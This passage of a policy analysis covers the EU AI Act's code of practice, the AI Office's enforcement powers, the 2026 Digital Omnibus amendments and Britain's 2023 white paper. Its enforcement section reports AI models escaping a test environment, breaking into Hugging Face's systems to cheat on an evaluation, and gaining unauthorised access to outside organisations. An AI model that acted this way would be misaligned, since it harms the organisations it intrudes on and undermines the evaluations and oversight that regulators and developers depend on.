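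How much protection was lost for models below the threshold depends on the harm. Catastrophic misuse was the smallest concern in 2023, when models trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs were generally weaker than GPT-4, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model if it proves dangerous. Bias does not depend on size in the same way. A small model can rank job applicants unfairly, and Parliament would have required its developer to check the training data. Now the company that builds the hiring tool has to find the problem, often without access to that data. Documentation is a weak substitute for those checks, and most open-source models have hardly any.

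Dropping the risk assessment and data checks for smaller models therefore comes close to crowding out. Industrial policy was clearly part of the reason, but the three governments were not solely responsible. Parliament had conceded the principle of tiers in October, before the governments published their paper, and practical doubts about applying one long list of requirements to every model would have supported tiers even if there had been no national champion to protect. The governments' intervention is a more plausible cause of the pressure in the last weeks to settle for a lighter text, though they did not get the voluntary regime they had asked for.

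The surviving duties have also affected Mistral, the company that France wanted to protect. In its *Mistral Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models recorded that Mistral gave no information about its training data and made clear that it does not do so. By August 2026 Mistral AI (2026) had completed the Act's training data summary for Ministral 3 3B, a model far too small to have systemic risk. The summary names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and describes the other public datasets only in general terms.

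## The EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2025: code of practice and enforcement

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the safety duties for models with systemic risk in four short clauses. They don't specify which risks a developer must test for, who should do the testing or how many days count as "undue delay" in reporting a serious incident. The Act left these details to a code of practice, so the dispute that the 2023 deal had settled in principle resumed over the code.

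Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code of practice, in working groups whose chairs included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 participants could comment, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The first draft appeared in November 2024. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

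Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### From first draft to final text

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with its final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
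|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" independent expert testing before release | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
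| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses, with no fixed deadline | Serious incidents, with deadlines starting at two days |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| Numerical or other specific indicators | Planned | None |

The code calls for outside evaluation of models, which Parliament had wanted but failed to get into the final Act in the 2023 negotiations. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The drafters had worried from the start about the shortage of qualified evaluators, and asked in the first draft how the code should allow for the industry's "current immaturity". The exception for a failed search is therefore an ordinary compromise, though a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

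Incident reporting now has fixed deadlines, which inspectors can check much more easily than "undue delay". According to the law firm BCLP, a developer must report within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the final commitment, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, covers serious incidents and no longer makes near-misses reportable in their own right. Aviation regulators collect near-misses because they expose faults before anyone dies, and the omission mattered within a year.

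The drafters also dropped their planned performance indicators. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told readers not to expect any in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Without indicators, developers have more freedom to decide what counts as a good test, and the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has less to judge those tests against.

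### What companies, Washington and campaigners wanted

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the campaign groups that had documented the lobbying in 2023, interviewed insiders and obtained company papers about the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes workshops where model developers met the working group chairs directly. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other participants, about 350 organisations, mostly submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them. Civil society groups got a separate workshop only after the third draft. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels.

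Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the Act. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the US government called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. The duties for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule that August.

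Campaigners wanted the code to require developers to guard against abuses of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and violations of privacy. Their clearest loss was on discrimination. The second draft of the code separated mandatory "systemic risks" from "additional risks" that developers need only consider. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the optional list, and the drafters made that change in the third draft.

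The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that the drafters followed them, because there was also a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and small models can discriminate too. But the 2023 deal had already freed developers of smaller models from checking for bias, so developers of either kind of model can now leave the problem to the companies that build on their models. Those companies' duties come from high-risk rules that the EU has since postponed.

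Industrial policy probably contributed to this loss. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised an "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act and said the code would add no "extra burden". The drafters also needed signatures, since a voluntary code would achieve little if the leading developers rejected it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies would get enough concessions to make them sign. Part of the protection remains, because the final code still requires a structured search for systemic risks beyond the four in the table, including risks to fundamental rights. This is a partial case of crowding out, since the only stronger text was a non-binding draft.

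The final chapter also no longer lists automated AI research among the risks that every developer must assess, and instead treats it as a capability that developers should take into account when looking for risks. No published lobbying paper explains the change. The subject has grown more important since, and in November 2026 the AI Office briefed its advisory forum on it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

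### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August also included Germany's Aleph Alpha, but no large Chinese developer.

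Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code after campaigning in 2023 against binding rules for foundation models, which suggests that they found it acceptable. Signing may add very little burden for a small European company, because the safety chapter doesn't apply to models without systemic risk. Small and medium-sized companies that fall under the chapter are allowed to give less detail in their model reports.

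In its guidelines, the Commission promises more trust to developers that sign the code of practice and warns others to expect more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta, which refused to sign, has the same legal duties as Google but should therefore face closer questioning about them.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year, developers had legal duties but the Commission had no power to enforce them. The AI Office held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can use them in stages:

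1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including source code (Article 92).
3. It can order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). If the developer offers a remedy first, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
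4. It can impose the Act's fines, which for a large company can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Article 101).

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined for refusing a request for information. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for such refusals as for breaking a safety duty, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent. Models released before August 2025 have a longer transition, until August 2027.

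### The Hugging Face intrusion and the first requests

Days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment in July. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called Europe's response "silence", according to Soares.

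OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office as well as to the public, as *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) confirms. Critics also complained that Brussels had learned of it from a company blog post, which is misleading, but they were right that the regulator depended on OpenAI to inform it.

A second case shows the problem with that dependence. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no incident report. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. It had also not reported an incident in which its agents turned a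 German-language website into an improvised message board. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If the first draft's duty to report near-misses had survived, OpenAI would have had much less room to keep such cases to itself.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright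 rules. A company that ignores a simple request risks a fine only if the Commission sends another.

On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Virkkunen described the information requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been,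 where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

These are all uses of the Commission's mildest power. By early December it had not announced any model evaluations, orders or fines. Four months is not long for such cases, and Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early proceedings against large online platforms led to a fine in their first year.

The Commission may also lose the legal argument over whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the code covers a model's whole life. Bastians and Herbosch think that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but that similar incidents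 in future may fall outside the duty. If the exemption applies, the EU would have little power over accidents with unreleased models, however serious.

### Promotion of industry or ordinary shortage

According to Stan, the unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares a slightly different figure of 38 for the AI safety team, along with 34 for the compliance team, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If it fills them all, the two teams will have about 110 people, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

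The other half of the staff do different work. The European Commission describes an office that enforces the rules for models and also promotes "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". This dual mandate makes neglect of enforcement more likely, but is not evidence that it has happened. No published document shows that officials kept the enforcement teams small to help industry, and the Commission has asked to enlarge them by half, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted weak enforcement. A shortage of specialists explains their size better, because few people can test a frontier model and AI companies compete to hire them. The Commission is trying to make up for the shortage with outside firms and a panel of 60 scientists.

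Favouring domestic companies is also an unlikely motive, since most of the developers that the safety team supervises are American. Fear of American retaliation is more plausible. After Brussels announced a fine of 890 million euros against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the American government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on its commercial interests (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). This fear could make the Commission slow to fine anyone, whatever the size of its staff. Wanting European businesses to adopt the newest models quickly could have the same effect, and that would be a pro-industry motive.

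The AI Office's small staff would count as crowding out if member states or Parliament refused the new posts for the sake of competitiveness, but so far it doesn't. Meanwhile the office has to choose which harms to pursue, and its advisers disagree. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control. If it does, enforcers will also give little attention to discrimination, which is already off the code's mandatory list.

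## The EU's 2026 amendments: the Digital Omnibus on AI

After discrimination was removed from the code of practice's mandatory list, the companies that build hiring tools and other sensitive systems were mainly responsible for finding it. Their duties under the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to December 2027. The regulation is commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because an omnibus is a bill that amends many rules at once.

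### From the Draghi report to the amending law

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He argued that accumulated rules raise compliance costs and keep new companies out of markets, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. He recommended simplifying EU law, with special consideration for small and medium-sized companies. His argument concerned the combined burden of regulation, and it could not show whether a particular AI duty cost more than it was worth. The duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so nobody could measure their cost.

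The Commission launched a simplification programme in February 2025 and has since proposed around a dozen omnibus bills, on subjects from defence to chemicals. It proposed one for the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* gives the practical reason that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and presents the bill as a way to strengthen Europe's "position as the AI continent". In the consultation, several business representatives asked for a delay, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for one. Small companies mostly asked for guidance and tools rather than changes to the law.

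The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and there were no alternative policies worth comparing. Niestadt points out that the Commission's guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice of policies. Alternatives did exist, since the Council and Parliament soon chose a different method for setting the dates.

The Commission estimated that companies would save up to 429.5 million euros a year. It attributed 222.75 million of this to ending their duty to train staff in AI, 68 to 204 million to delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and 2.5 million to lighter rules for mid-sized companies. The estimates do not include the cost of harm that the affected duties might have prevented.

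The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but reached one in early May. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table draws on Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the law firm Cuatrecasas' clause-by-clause account, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

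| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed high-risk uses | Six months after standards or other tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for high-risk products | Twelve months after they are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
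| Staff training in AI (AI literacy) | Governments encourage it; companies' duty ends | As the Commission | Companies support it | Companies support it |
| Public registration of systems that their makers judge not high-risk | Ends | Stays, simplified | Stays, simplified | Stays, simplified |
| Machinery | No special rule | Guidance on overlaps with product laws | Lighter duties for all products under sector laws | Moves to the machinery law |
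| Privileges of small companies | Extend to mid-sized ones | As the Commission | As the Commission, with changes on fines | Extend to mid-sized ones, with an exception on fines |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No ban | Ban on both | Ban on sexual deepfakes | Ban on both |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

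### Later dates and missing standards

For high-risk AI systems, the Act requires companies to manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments delayed them by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. Cuatrecasas treats both groups as postponed from August 2026, but that was the original date only for the listed uses.

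The official reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Companies could have tried to comply without standards, but each would have had to decide for itself how much bias testing was enough, and an inspector might have disagreed.

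People with no interest in weaker rules accepted that the shortage caused problems. The EU's data protection authorities opposed several of the proposed cuts but supported the general aim of fixing implementation problems. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the longer timetable reasonable.

The Commission also cited delays in appointing the bodies that certify high-risk systems. These delays matter for products but hardly at all for most listed uses, because among those uses the Act currently involves outside certifiers only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. For the other listed uses, such as hiring, makers assess their own systems.

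Governments were partly responsible for the delays they cited. Member states were late to appoint their supervisors, and the Commission was late with guidance. The Commission could also have written common specifications, which the Act allows as a substitute when standards are missing. But no published document shows that officials held back standards or appointments to help industry. Without such evidence, the postponement is not a case of crowding out.

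Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started before December 2027 if standards had been ready early. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates for certainty, and set them at the latest the proposal allowed. This lets companies plan, but the public will not benefit from earlier duties if the standards are ready sooner. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for these dates. This is weak evidence of its influence, since both dates were already in the Commission's text as final deadlines.

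### How a delay becomes a lasting exemption

A later start date usually delays protection. For some systems protection may never come, because the AI Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin. The omnibus moved the cut-off to the new dates and clarified that a single sale before then is enough for a system to qualify.

Take an invented company that makes software for ranking job applicants' CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example of a high-risk use:

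1. On 20 November 2027 the company sells its program to one employer. That puts this type and model on the market.
2. On 2 December the high-risk duties begin. The program is exempt because the first sale came earlier.
3. Over the next three years the company sells the same version to 500 more employers. It needs no certification and has no additional obligations, provided that the design stays the same.
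4. In 2031 it replaces the ranking model with a new one. If this is a significant change to the design, the company must now meet every high-risk duty.

A rival that launches an identical program on 3 December 2027 must meet those duties from the first day. The exemption also covers employers that use the older program, so they have none of the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee them.

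Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Someone applying for a job with a city council will have the Act's protection by then, but someone applying to a supermarket that uses the exempt program may never have it. The original date would have limited this open-ended exemption to hiring tools first sold before August 2026, and the omnibus extends it to every tool first sold in the following 16 months.

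Many of these tools will probably lose the exemption, because software companies often redesign their products to keep customers. But the rule also discourages redesigns. If a company discovers that its program marks down women, a thorough redesign could subject the company to all the duties it has avoided. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but rejected applicants seldom know how a program scored them.

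The omnibus does remove one obstacle to checking for bias. To find out whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group, its maker may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. A new Article 4a allows makers and users of AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the Council and Parliament restored the stricter one. Until December 2027, the Act allows the maker of a hiring tool to use this data to check for discrimination but does not require the check.

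### Machinery

The Commission's bill left machinery under the AI Act. In negotiations, Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties for all products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices and toys. Business associations asked for much the same in a joint letter on 12 March 2026. The final law lightens these duties only for machinery, and that limit was an important concession to the other side.

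AI in machines now falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to it through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself and which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. These additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

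Ståhl and Romani (2026), both leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, set out the trade unions' objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a warehouse forklift with AI that is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise a person, and only the driver's reaction prevents an accident. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The AI Act's testing and record-keeping duties are meant to prevent such failures or make it possible to investigate them.

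Ståhl and Romani blame the change on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and say it leaves workers' protections unsettled until 2028. They are right that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI rules yet. But the AI Act's duties for products were not yet in force either, and the omnibus postponed them for all other products to the same day, so the wait results from the general delay. If the Commission finishes on time and copies the requirements faithfully, the move to the machinery law will not weaken workers' protections beyond that delay.

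The risk lies in that condition. The AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically in August 2028, while the new ones depend on the Commission writing them, and it was late with much of its guidance on the Act. Manufacturers may meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act, but as Ståhl and Romani observe, a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one. Whether this change crowds out a safety requirement depends on the text of the delegated acts.

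The unions also worry about the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk. The omnibus excludes AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, but it keeps any component whose failure would endanger people, so the forklift's brake would still count. Ståhl and Romani are concerned that a further narrowing might exclude it.

The omnibus could produce more transfers like this one. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. The law allows this only if the overall level of protection does not fall. That condition is close to the "similar effect" test for crowding out, but the Commission will be the first to judge whether its own decisions meet it.

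### Duties that became lighter

Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies that sell or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and governments to encourage training, and the Council largely accepted that text. Parliament insisted that companies keep a duty. Under the final wording, which follows Parliament's version, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

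This is a small case of crowding out. The law's preamble cites the burden on companies, particularly small ones, as a reason for the change. Missing technical standards could not justify it, because companies don't need them to train their staff. The loss is modest, since the old duty was vague too. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that users of high-risk systems have stricter training duties elsewhere in the Act, but those duties now start in December 2027.

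The decision on registration was closer. Some systems in the listed fields do only narrow tasks, such as sorting files, and their makers may decide that they are not high-risk. The Act requires makers to register these systems in a public database, where regulators and campaigners can look for companies that have wrongly exempted themselves. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty. More than a hundred million euros of savings did not depend on abolishing it, and the Council and Parliament both restored a simpler version. Makers no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider the system safe enough, but they must still write an assessment, which national authorities can request.

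The omnibus also extends small companies' privileges to "small mid-caps". These have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They may use simpler technical documentation, and their quality management can be proportionate to their size. The maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty is usually the higher of 15 million euros and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but for these companies it is the lower of the two. For a company with a turnover of 150 million euros, the maximum falls from 15 million to 4.5 million.

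The omnibus reduces paperwork and maximum fines for mid-caps, but it doesn't excuse them from any requirement for high-risk systems. The lower maximum also doesn't apply to fines for using or selling banned systems. A company of 700 people can still sell a hiring tool that scores millions of applicants, so its size is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

### What lawmakers added

The omnibus also added a safety requirement that the Commission had not proposed. By March 2026 both the Council and Parliament wanted to ban "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. Lewis Silkin credits Parliament with adding the ban during the final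 negotiations, but the Council's March position already included it.

A seller breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose, or if the seller lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes to the system. Safeguards include filters, refusal training and systems for reporting abuse, so a general image generator with effective ones remains legal. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The ban on child abuse material has an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety tests.

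The ban on nudifier apps is stricter than any rule the omnibus removed, and it took effect within months. It prevents a different harm, so it does not help applicants whom a hiring tool treats unfairly. The ban was also politically easy, because few legitimate businesses depend on these apps and lawmakers could support it without giving up any hoped-for European growth.

The AI Office also gained power. It already supervised general-purpose models. It now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Council extended the rule for developers' own models to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also left police, border control and financial services largely to national authorities.

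For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal offices and order companies to correct faults. It can also fine them and charge them up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. National authorities with good reason to suspect a breach may ask the AI Office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. These powers could make enforcement against large companies more consistent, but until the high-risk duties begin, there will be little to enforce beyond the Act's bans and transparency rules.

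The Commission's memorandum estimates that supervising these systems and running a new test environment for innovative products would take the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other posts. The remaining 38 match the number of new posts the Commission has requested for the AI Office. If these are the same posts, they will mostly cover new tasks and do less to relieve the small teams that supervise models. The test environment, which gives smaller companies priority access, also adds to the office's promotional work and so strengthens its dual mandate.

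### Standards or competitiveness

The two members who led the bill through Parliament explained it differently. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and said building technology companies in Europe must become simpler. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, described the bill as a way to give companies legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure and strengthening protection where possible. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the groups that had tracked the earlier lobbying, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

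Missing standards are a good explanation for not starting in August 2026, but not for letting a hiring tool sold during the delay keep its exemption after the standards arrive. Lawmakers could have set a final deadline for private companies, as the Act does for systems intended for public authorities. Instead, they apparently kept the old grace period and moved the cut-off, which looks more like inertia than a decision to favour industry. The effect is close to crowding out, because applicants permanently lose protection and nothing replaces it. The evidence of motive is only general, since Kokalari's remarks and the simplification programme tie the bill as a whole, not this clause in particular, to competitiveness.

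The delay is also an odd way to promote European companies, because it lowers costs for every seller, including the American companies whose lobby welcomed it. The Digital SME Alliance called the bill a step forward but warned that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

Some critics wanted much more deregulation, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has merely bought itself time. This supports the official claim that the substance of the high-risk rules survived, since a critic looking for real cuts found few. But Raposo's argument underrates the importance of the delay. Because the grace period is open-ended, the starting date determines which products the rules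 will ever cover.

Industry complained that simplification came too slowly. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the whole simplification programme. They found it slow, costly and complicated, and BusinessEurope's Martynas Barysas said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. The complaint about speed was fair in the case of AI. The omnibus took effect less than a week before the deadline it postponed, so companies that had prepared on time had probably already paid for much of the work, while those that had waited saved the money.

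Companies have learned that a deadline can move at the last moment, which may weaken their preparations for December 2027. The law's preamble asks the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays, but some of the guidance is due uncomfortably late. Guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product laws are due by 1 August 2027, and a model plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September, three months before the first duties begin.

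## Britain's 2023 white paper: principles applied by existing regulators

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Britain's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that proposed to regulate AI without a new law or regulator. It set out five principles: AI should be safe and secure, it should be open enough for people to understand, it should be fair, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply these principles within their own powers. For example, the medicines regulator would apply them to diagnostic software and the financial regulator to insurance pricing. The principles had no legal force, and the government said they created no new rights or routes to redress.

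### Reasons for not legislating

The government argued that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. It also thought a dedicated AI regulator would complicate and probably conflict with the work of existing expert regulators. It held that risk depends on use, so a chatbot that answers a clothing retailer's customers needs less supervision than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

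France, Germany and Italy made much the same argument for regulating uses rather than models when they opposed EU rules for foundation models in November 2023. But the AI Act they were negotiating already included strict duties for sensitive uses, whereas Britain imposed no new duties on models or uses.

The first of the white paper's three objectives was growth. The second was public trust, which the government wanted because people who distrust AI will not buy it. The government therefore accepted that safety helps the market, but it relied on non-binding principles.

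Some regulators warned the government that they lacked a legal basis for applying the principles. The government responded by proposing a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, to be introduced when parliamentary time allowed. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could decide that its sector needed no action. The government reserved the right to drop the duty if its monitoring suggested it was unnecessary.

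### The 2024 response

In February 2024 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) in response to 409 written submissions. Most respondents supported the duty on regulators, though nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further legal measures. Most also thought that people harmed by AI had no adequate way to seek redress. Half agreed that the plan balanced innovation against risk, while some objected that it put growth ahead of safety.

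The government welcomed support for the duty but postponed introducing it. It said it would "not rush to legislate" and acknowledged concerns that haste could disrupt responsible innovation. In the meantime, it asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

The government also gave regulators £10 million to develop their AI skills and tools. An equal split among the 14 bodies it had written to would have given each about £700,000, enough for a small team of specialists for a year or two. On the same day, the government announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs. Research costs more than supervision, but £10 million was still very little for a plan that relied entirely on regulators' expertise.

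Labour took office in July 2024 and kept this approach for most uses of AI, while promising a separate law for the most powerful models. Neither party has introduced the duty on regulators.

### Who could act on a biased hiring tool

The white paper's example was a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists candidates. If an employer used such software to rank CVs and rejected the lowest 80 per cent unread, and the software marked down women, several bodies could act under laws that were not written for AI.

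| Who can act | Legal basis | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant | Equality Act 2010 | Sue the employer for compensation in an employment tribunal |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality Acts 2006 and 2010 | Investigate, demand a plan to end the discrimination, or support the applicant's case |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Demand documents, order the employer to stop, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
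| The inspectorate for employment agencies | Employment Agencies Act 1973 | Prosecute an agency, or ask a tribunal to ban someone from running one |

These are serious powers, and discrimination is illegal whether a manager or a program is responsible, but the powers are hard to use. The applicant has to suspect that software made the decision, and then find out how it treated other people. The inspectorate can act only if an agency was involved. The main duties fall on the employer, so if the maker sells the same faulty program to 500 companies, each company may face a separate claim.

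Data protection law requires the employer, before using the program, to assess the risks to the people whose data it processes. This is the nearest British equivalent of the EU's risk assessment for high-risk systems. But the employer doesn't have to test for bias by a recognised method or publish the result, and nobody has to approve the program before its maker sells it. The white paper envisaged joint guidance from the regulators on bias checks and ways to challenge decisions, which would help conscientious employers but wouldn't add any legal duties.

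One of the binding protections has since become weaker. UK data protection law used to forbid software from making decisions with serious effects on people by itself, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorised it, or the person explicitly consented. In its 2024 response the government said a pending data bill would "clarify" people's rights in such cases. That bill lapsed at the election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change. Employers may now use software to make these decisions about job applicants on most legal grounds, provided they tell applicants, let them object and give them access to a human reviewer. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

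### How growth goals reached the regulators

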